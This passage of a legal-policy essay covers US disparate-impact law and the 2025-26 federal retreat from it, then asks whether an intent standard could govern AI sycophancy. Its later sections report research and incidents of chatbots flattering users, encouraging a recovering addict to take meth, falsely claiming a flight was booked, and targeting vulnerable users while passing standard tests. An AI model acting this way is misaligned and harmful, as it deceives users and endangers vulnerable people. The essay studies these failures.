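2. The employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The plaintiff must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

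The first step rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as a lack of qualifications or vacancies. The second makes the employer commit to a reason that the plaintiff can challenge.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that at the second step the employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision. A manager's testimony that another candidate was better qualified can be enough. The Court rejected an appeals court's requirement that the employer prove its stated reason was the true one. The plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion on discrimination throughout the case.

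A plaintiff can prove that the employer's reason was false and still lose. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house for prisoners, lost his job after a series of disciplinary charges. The trial judge didn't believe the employer's reasons but thought a personal grudge might explain the dismissal. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), five justices held that a court that disbelieves the employer may find discrimination but doesn't have to. The four dissenters objected that this rule was too lenient on employers who give false evidence.

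Several judges now think the framework does more harm than good. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that the prima facie case had become "a largely unnecessary sideshow", because by the time a court rules, the employer has nearly always given its reason. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected more broadly that judges invented the framework and that it doesn't fit the statute. Since 1991 a plaintiff has been able to win by showing that a protected trait was one motivating factor, even if the employer also had a genuine lawful reason. A test for pretext can miss such cases. The majority in *Ames* assumed without deciding that the framework applied, so it remains in use for now.

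### *Griggs*: a good motive is not enough

Duke Power openly discriminated at its Dan River power station in North Carolina until 1965. It employed Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four departments. The Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) describes how the company then dropped the racial restriction but made a high-school diploma a condition for moving out of the Labor Department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company also began requiring new employees to earn satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests for any job outside the Labor Department.

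Later that year, the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The required scores were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so they would have excluded about half of all graduates. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still performing satisfactorily and winning promotions. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

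The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose in these requirements, and the company had some evidence of goodwill, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court acknowledged the tuition payments but ruled against the company without dissent. It held that Title VII is aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. A practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer can't show that the practice is related to job performance. Good intentions don't excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure ability to do the job.

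In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court required the employer's evidence to be of reasonable quality. Four months before trial, a paper mill hired a psychologist to show that its tests predicted good work. The psychologist spent half a day at the plant and left the company's managers to carry out the study, which compared test scores with supervisors' vague opinions about which workers were better. The Court found the study inadequate. It also said that even if a test is job-related, the plaintiff may show that another selection method would serve the employer's legitimate interests without a similar racial effect, which would suggest that the test was a pretext for discrimination.

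### Who has to persuade the court

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made impact claims harder to win. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. An appeals court had accepted these percentages as a prima facie case, but the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the Court feared that employers would otherwise adopt quotas as their only practical protection.

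*Wards Cove* also held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, while the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed that holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement that workers identify a practice. The burdens now compare as follows:

| Step | Intent claim under *McDonnell Douglas* | Impact claim under *Wards Cove* | Impact claim since 1991 |
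|---|---|---|---|
| First | The plaintiff must prove facts that suggest discrimination. | The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. | The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. |
| Second | The employer must produce a lawful reason but need not persuade the court. | The employer must produce a business justification; the plaintiff must persuade the court that it is inadequate. | The employer must produce evidence and persuade the court that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. |
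| Third | The plaintiff must persuade the court that the reason is a pretext for discrimination. | The plaintiff must prove that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. | The plaintiff must prove that the employer refuses an alternative with less impact that serves its legitimate needs. |

The second step makes a large practical difference. Suppose an employer says that an aptitude test identifies careful workers, the plaintiff's expert says it doesn't, and the judge finds both equally convincing. The employer would lose under the rule in force since 1991, but would have won under *Wards Cove*.

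The 1991 Act also lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. This could matter for a computer system that combines hundreds of factors into a single score.

Intent still affects what a plaintiff can win. A court can award back pay and order changes whether or not the discrimination was intentional, but compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII are available only if it was. An employer also can't use business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. So employers can be liable for impact alone, but the law treats intentional discrimination as more serious. California's flattery law similarly triples the maximum penalty for intentional violations.

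### The four-fifths rule

Courts and agencies have to decide whether a disparity is large enough to matter before they ask whether it is justified. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for this decision. The agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate of any group.

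Suppose 48 of 80 applicants in group A pass a hiring process, compared with 12 of 40 in group B. The calculation is short:

- Group A's rate is 48 / 80 = 60%.
- Group B's rate is 12 / 40 = 30%.
- The ratio is 30% / 60% = 0.5, well below 0.8.

For group B to reach four-fifths of group A's rate, at least 48% of its members would have to pass. That means 20 of the 40, or eight more than did.

The ratio doesn't prove that the employer meant to exclude anyone, and it doesn't rule out chance. Chance is a poor explanation for these numbers, because if both groups were equally likely to pass, a gap this large would appear only about two or three times in a thousand. But if each group had ten applicants, and six passed in one and three in the other, the ratio would still be 0.5 and chance could easily explain it. In large samples, a difference can satisfy the rule and still be too large to attribute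 to chance. If 600 of 1,000 pass in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the rule, but the difference is almost certainly real. The guidelines allow for both situations, so the rule is a starting point for an investigation.

Large differences in failure rates can also pass the rule when failures are rare. If 98% of one group and 90% of the other pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, even though members of the second group fail five times as often.

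The ratio also doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the hiring process consists of a written test and a requirement to hold a driving licence. All 80 people in group A have a licence, but only 20 of the 40 in group B do. Of those 20, 12 pass the test. The pass rate among people with a licence is 60% in both groups, so the whole disparity comes from the licence requirement. A plaintiff will lose at the first step by challenging the test, but will probably get past it by challenging the licence requirement.

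Even then, the practice may be lawful. The employer should have little trouble at the second step if the job is driving a van, but will probably lose if it is answering telephones. If employees have to drive only after six months of training, the plaintiff might succeed at the third step by proposing that the employer hire people who agree to get a licence within that time.

### Hidden motives or needless barriers

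Lawyers have never agreed on why an employer that meant no harm should be liable. One explanation is that liability for impact exposes hidden intent. A prejudiced employer won't admit its motive but may adopt a requirement that excludes the people it dislikes. If the requirement excludes many of them and does nothing for the business, prejudice is a likely reason for it.

The Office of Legal Counsel adopted a strong version of this view in its June 9, 2026 opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office described impact liability as a device to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia. It concluded that courts should impose this liability only where a practice reflects a significant likelihood of such discrimination. It relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part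 of the Voting Rights Act to require circumstances that create a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

The other explanation is that the law removes unjustified barriers whether or not anyone intended them. Fiss, a legal scholar, reads *Griggs* as a theory of "cumulative responsibility". Black workers had received inferior schooling, and an employer that set educational requirements would add to that disadvantage even if it hadn't caused it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says more simply in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

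The two explanations lead to different results when an employer can prove its good faith. A company might buy an intelligence test from a reputable publisher, never look at applicants' race, and be surprised to learn of a disparity. The company should win if the law's purpose is to detect hidden intent, but it should have to show that the test is useful if the purpose is to remove barriers.

*Griggs* fits the second explanation better. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, and the justices expressly declined to fault that finding. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was controversial and that Duke Power introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. This is good reason to suspect Duke Power of discriminatory intent, but the Court did not give that suspicion as the reason for its decision.

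The choice also determines how strong an employer's justification must be. An inference of bad motive weakens as soon as the employer offers any sensible reason. The office therefore concluded that a practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and that many common requirements are presumptively job-related. Its examples include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the two kinds of requirement at issue when Duke Power lost its case. This presumption is also in tension with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to persuade the court that its practice is job-related.

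Supporters of the barrier view want evidence that a requirement is useful. The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, lists requirements that can exclude capable workers, including unnecessary degrees, credit checks, limits on commuting distance and AI reviews of résumés. An employer might adopt any of these out of habit, without thinking about race or sex.

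The third step shows the disagreement most clearly. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with no disadvantages has probably chosen the original practice at least partly because of its unequal effect. If the alternative costs more or works less well, the refusal has an innocent explanation. This is a reasonable way to infer motive, but an employer might also refuse out of inertia, and on the barrier view it should still lose the case.

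It is uncertain how equal the alternative must be. The office requires the plaintiff to prove that it is as effective, taking cost into account, and cites *Wards Cove*. But Congress tied this part of the 1991 Act to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. A 1988 opinion that treated cost as relevant partly supports the office's position, but only four justices joined it.

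### Quotas and causes

The main objection to impact liability is that it pushes employers to discriminate. If unequal results can lead to a lawsuit, an employer may decide that equal results are safest, and the easiest way to get them is to hire by race.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the usual example. New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral examinations to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. About 58% of white candidates (25 of 43) passed the lieutenants' examination, compared with about 32% of Black candidates (6 of 19), a ratio of 0.54. The city discarded the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue if it used them, and firefighters who had done well then sued.

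The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for those firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, and that fear of an impact claim did not excuse it. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable, meaning evidence that the examinations were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. A ratio below four-fifths did not meet that standard. In a separate opinion, Scalia wrote that impact liability puts "a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such liability is constitutional.

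The Office of Legal Counsel extended this argument, noting that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so employers would have to think about race constantly. In its view, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

Defenders of impact liability can answer that an employer has a better option than quotas, which is to drop requirements that don't predict good work. Dropping such a test helps anyone who would have failed it, whatever their race. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. These answers are stronger for a useless test than for a moderately useful one, where the employer can't be sure that a court will accept its evidence and may prefer to avoid the risk. (The constitutional part of the objection has little bearing on sycophancy,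 because a developer can reduce flattery for everyone without classifying users by race.)

The Court tried to limit the pressure toward quotas in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas agency that distributed tax credits for low-income housing had approved them for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. A nonprofit argued that this kept Black families in segregated neighbourhoods.

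The Court accepted, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims. It gave some support to both explanations of their purpose, describing them as a way to remove arbitrary barriers and to counter disguised prejudice. But it insisted on safeguards. A statistical disparity isn't enough by itself, and the plaintiff must satisfy a "robust causality requirement" by tying the disparity to one of the defendant's policies. Defendants must also be able to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

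When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the nonprofit because it had not shown that a specific policy caused the disparity. Many things besides the agency's choices affect where low-income housing goes, including land prices, local opposition and which projects builders propose.

### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order to end the use of impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says the order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to repeal or amend Title VI regulations that allowed them. Title VI covers discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals.

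The Justice Department removed impact provisions from its Title VI rules in December 2025. Other agencies followed over about seven months, the National Law Review reports. The Education Department did so in July 2026, when it decided to stop treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). By August the FTC had also abandoned discrimination cases based on impact. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency considered such cases beyond its authority without proof of specific intent. The decision did not change the FTC's separate test for deception.

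The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion extended the retreat to employment. It declared the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, and it criticized their technical demands on employers, such as 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes how the federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31.

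The EEOC has been withdrawing its own policies as well. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also planned to repeal its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency aims to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. The agency has sent the repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

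Another proposed change would affect the evidence. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Critics replied that the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The reports can't prove an impact claim, because they don't show how many applicants pass a particular test, but they help investigators decide where to look.

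Impact liability in employment remains the law under Title VII in late 2026, but the main federal agency responsible for enforcing it has largely stopped. Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new statute. Private plaintiffs, states and cities can still bring impact claims, according to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. But private plaintiffs will have to pay for most of the statistical work, and courts will decide whether to accept the Justice Department's narrower reading.

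### Texas and Colorado

States have had to make the same choice for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Texas chose an intent standard. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The words "by itself" still allow the *Arlington Heights* approach, in which courts consider an unequal effect as evidence alongside internal documents and the sequence of events.

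Getting those documents may be difficult. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, apart from some follow-up sanctions by state agencies, and injured people can't sue under it. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand "high-level" descriptions of a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, along with the developer's performance metrics and any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. A company then has 60 days after notice to correct a violation and avoid a lawsuit. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

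The Texas law also forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm because its developer had trained it to please users.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. But the state repealed the Act before it took effect. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute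 Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new law gives individuals rights when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. These rights don't depend on intent or unequal effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists disclosure that the company uses such a system, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct information, and meaningful human review.

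Suppose an AI system screens the 120 applicants from the earlier example and passes 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and nobody intended the difference. The Texas law doesn't forbid this. Colorado's original Act might have, if the disparity was unlawful and the companies had failed to take reasonable care. Under the law that replaced it, a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and a human review, but she might never learn that her group passed half as often, because the gap shows only when someone compares all the results. In both states she could still bring an impact claim against the employer under Title VII, if she could get the pass rates.

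## Judging by training intent: what it could mean and the case for it

Texas chose an intent standard for discrimination by AI systems. A similar sycophancy law would forbid training a chatbot with the intent to flatter its users. Few developers would admit to that intent, and probably few have it. They choose rewards, look at test results and decide when a model is ready, and flattery can result from those decisions in several ways. The law would have to specify which of these ways count as intent.

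### From wanting flattery to failing to check

Suppose a chatbot tells Maya that her houseplant plan is brilliant. The developer might have arrived at that reply in any of these ways:

1. It wanted users flattered, and told its raters to prefer replies that praise them.
2. It rewarded engagement, and flattery turned out to keep people talking.
3. It rewarded approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, because it wanted useful replies. Flattery was a by-product.
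4. It learned that the chatbot flattered people and released it anyway.
5. It never checked.

Under the *Feeney* test, a developer intends flattery only if it chose its training at least partly because flattery would result. The test clearly covers a developer that wanted users flattered, but engagement rewards are harder to classify. People normally intend the means they choose. A burglar who breaks a window to get in intends to break it, even if he would have preferred an open door. So a developer that rewards long sessions because it expects flattery to prolong them intends the flattery. But managers may reward long sessions without thinking about how the chatbot will achieve them. In that case they didn't choose flattery as a means, so the developer didn't intend it, even though the reward and the chatbot are the same.

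Weaker tests depend on what the developer knew. A knowledge test requires only that the developer was practically certain flattery would result. A recklessness test requires only that the developer was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason.

| What the developer did | "Because of" test | Knowledge test | Recklessness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted users flattered | Violation | Violation | Violation |
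| Rewarded engagement | Violation if it counted on flattery to prolong use | Violation if it was practically certain of flattery | Violation if it took a known, serious risk without good reason |
| Rewarded approval, wanting useful replies | No violation | Violation if it was practically certain of flattery | Violation if it took a known, serious risk without good reason |
| Knew of the flattery and released the chatbot anyway | No violation, unless it kept the flattery for its benefits | Violation | Violation, unless it had a good reason |
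| Never checked | No violation | No violation | Violation only if it was aware of a serious risk |

Covering every developer that never checked would require a negligence test, which compares a developer's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. That is a duty of care like California's, and calling it an intent standard would be misleading.

A rule based on intent also has to specify what the developer must have intended. Suppose a developer makes an app that sends daily compliments to people going through a divorce. The developer intends to flatter them and tells them so, and the app may do them good. A rule against intending flattery would forbid this app, while a rule against intending harm would allow it but also excuse nearly every company that trains on engagement, because hardly any of them intend to harm their users. A more workable test might be whether the developer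 intended, or knowingly accepted, praise that users would mistake for an honest assessment.

### The developer's intent and the model's

A chatbot can behave as though it had its own aims, which are easy to confuse with the developer's. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation by AI in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings therefore has an incentive to praise Maya's plan if praise delights her. A system has intent, in the paper's sense, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A chatbot might meet this definition if it reliably praised people who reward praise and was blunt with people who reward bluntness, but one burst of praise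 produced by chance wouldn't be enough.

Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them, and Maya presumably takes the praise as a judgment of her plan. Harm is usually a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

None of this depends on what the company wanted. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it, and they insist that designers remain responsible for safety even then. Conversely, a simple script that prints "Brilliant idea!" after every message has no plans or objectives, but the company that wrote it clearly intended to flatter.

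The distinction matters for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques without specifying whose purpose is meant. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the phrase through the system's own incentives, intent and covertness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources of an AI's intention, including its designers' intentions, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. Looking for intent inside the system is the least practical approach because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. The company's purpose is also a better basis for a penalty, because a fine can change the company's future behavior.

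### Engagement at Chai and hearts at Meta

Chai Research was open about its aim. Irvine and colleagues describe engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot, and they released their models and data publicly. But they didn't measure flattery, so their paper can't show whether flattery kept people talking. Something else might have, because Chai's chatbots play fictional characters, and a convincing villain may hold a user's attention better than a character who flatters them. The company trained its chatbot on novels because training on ordinary conversation made it bland.

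Chai's experiments also show that training for user approval can fail to increase engagement much. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the highest users could give, lengthened conversations by only about 1%, within the margin of error. One trained to predict whether the conversation would continue raised 30-day retention by 12%. Adding a second condition, that the user didn't ask the chatbot to try again, raised the gain to 30%. Chai clearly rewarded engagement, but on this evidence it would violate a "because of" rule only if the rule forbade aiming for engagement itself.

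At Meta, engagement and approval are harder to separate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of the company's chatbot on the heart reactions users can give its replies. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. Among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. They had also noticed that people tend to give hearts to encouraging, positive replies.

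The researchers combined the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful.

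The model also said goodbye more, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the higher weight. Some users who typed gibberish got repeated farewells.

The goodbyes are clearly a by-product. Nobody at Meta wanted them, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations is unlikely to increase engagement. The cheerful tone is different, because the researchers knew that hearts went to encouraging replies and chose hearts partly for that reason. A court could reasonably find that they intended the encouragement, but that isn't the same as intending sycophancy, since a chatbot can be very cheerful while telling Maya to keep her job. The drop in helpfulness is more worrying, and a company that released the higher-weight version after seeing these results would have knowingly accepted it. Han and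 colleagues favoured the lower weight.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product, although the documents come from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the behaviour as unintended. OpenAI says its teams usually test many small changes to a model separately and then combine the promising ones. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and one was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

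The combined model then did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers were uneasy about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy, and managers trusted the test results and user data over the testers' unease. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Researchers there were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

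The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, the chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you", according to *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), a legislative analysis of the California bill Newsom vetoed. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the chatbot, which took about 24 hours.

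OpenAI wrote in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account later that week, it called the decision to release the model "the wrong call". The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

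Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI wanted users flattered, and the quick withdrawal is some evidence that it didn't. OpenAI described the flattery as at least partly a by-product of rewarding approval. The release probably wouldn't meet a knowledge test for intent either, because "slightly off" falls well short of practical certainty.

Whether the company was reckless is harder to decide, and I expect reasonable judges to disagree. The company knew that sycophancy was a risk in this model, added a reward that could favour agreement, and had no test for sycophancy. It then released the model on a service with 500 million weekly users, despite a warning from its own experts. In the company's defence, the warning was vague and every measurement it had was favourable.

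OpenAI most clearly admits to not checking for sycophancy, which is the failure an intent standard is least able to cover. The standard applies differently from Sunday, once the company knew about the problem. If OpenAI had left the model running for another month because users liked it, that would have been a knowing release.

### How predictable flattery is

Whether a developer is reckless depends partly on how well it can predict what behavior a reward will produce. Sharma and colleagues tested how the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot scored replies to common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

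Using such a reward doesn't always increase sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier model, that behaviour became less common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how both can happen. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the preference training described earlier.) In a simplified case, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief gets one score and every reply that corrects it gets another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

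new odds = old odds × e^(β × g)

Here g is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training (odds of 0.25), and g is 0.2, as in the earlier example of raters who slightly prefer flattery.

- With weak pressure (β = 1), the model agrees 23% of the time after training.
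- With strong pressure (β = 10), it agrees 65% of the time.
- If the gap is −0.2, so that raters slightly favour corrections, strong pressure reduces agreement to 3%.

A small bias in the ratings can therefore become a large bias in the replies, toward whichever kind of reply scores higher. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, though, training has little to amplify.

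To test whether reward models more often favor agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

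So a developer can't assume that preference training will make its chatbot more sycophantic overall, but it can compare scores before training to find where sycophancy is likely to increase. It can also adjust those scores. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief would keep the rate at 20%. This requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. Sharma and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic replies.

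*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that sycophancy is built into training on preferences and no amount of preference data can remove it, because a choice between two replies can't fully separate "better" from "more agreeable". If this is right, every developer that trains on preferences knows it will get some flattery, and a knowledge test would cover most of the industry. But the claim seems too strong, because the same kind of training discourages agreement on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

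Thumbs-up ratings may be riskier than paid ratings because a user who holds a false belief also rates the reply, and may reward the chatbot for confirming that belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it. Ordinary quality control may not help much with paid raters, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may all lean the same way, so checking whether they agree won't expose the bias. That paper is about the raters' condition, not flattery, but the same problem would arise if most raters liked flattery.

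### Harm to a few users that standard tests miss

Training on user feedback can also produce something worse than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Meta model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its conversations with simulated users. Other language models produced both the users' messages and the ratings.

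In one setting, the users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and rated the chatbot well when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging such behaviour. California's analysis of AB 1064 quotes it telling Pedro, a taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine, that he needed "a small hit of meth to get through this week". In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell the user that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed with an error.

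The researchers then made the drug-use setting more realistic by letting only some users reward bad advice. Even when just 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 2% would have been 10 million people, though nobody knows the real proportion.

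Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

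These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. It does show that a chatbot can learn to single out vulnerable people even if its developer trains it only to get good ratings. Looking for intent in the model wouldn't have helped much. When Williams and colleagues let the model write down its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

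### The argument from blame and fair notice

The case for an intent standard has three premises:

1. Sycophancy is wrong because it exploits users for the developer's gain.
2. A company can't exploit people without an aim.
3. Developers control their own aims, so a rule about aims gives them fair notice of what to avoid.

If all three are true, it makes sense to punish the aim and to leave alone companies that never had it.

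Supporters of AB 1064 relied on something like the first premise. A coalition including Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, wrote that the harms to children were "not incidental" and resulted from design choices that exploited their psychological vulnerabilities for profit. Some users see products for adults the same way. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some people there interpreted the chatbot's habit of ending responses with "Would you like me to..." as a way to keep them engaged.

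But exploitation doesn't describe every case of flattery. Other people in the forum, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and felt that it helped them. It would be strange to tell all of them that the company was exploiting them. We can't tell from their posts whether the affirmation did them good, though, and some users worried that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on it.

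Exploitation isn't the only thing wrong with sycophancy. A free chatbot run by a charity gains nothing by agreeing that boiling removes lead from water, but a family that relies on the answer still drinks the lead. Exploitation explains why some sycophancy is especially bad, and perhaps why it deserves a higher penalty, but not why the rest should be lawful.

The second premise fits ordinary usage. If a shopkeeper overcharges a tourist because he misread the price tag, most people would call it a mistake and wouldn't say he exploited her. But if he notices the error that evening and keeps overcharging tourists because they don't complain, most people would say he is exploiting them. A company can likewise begin to exploit flattery it never planned. The example supports a knowledge test at least as well as a "because of" test.

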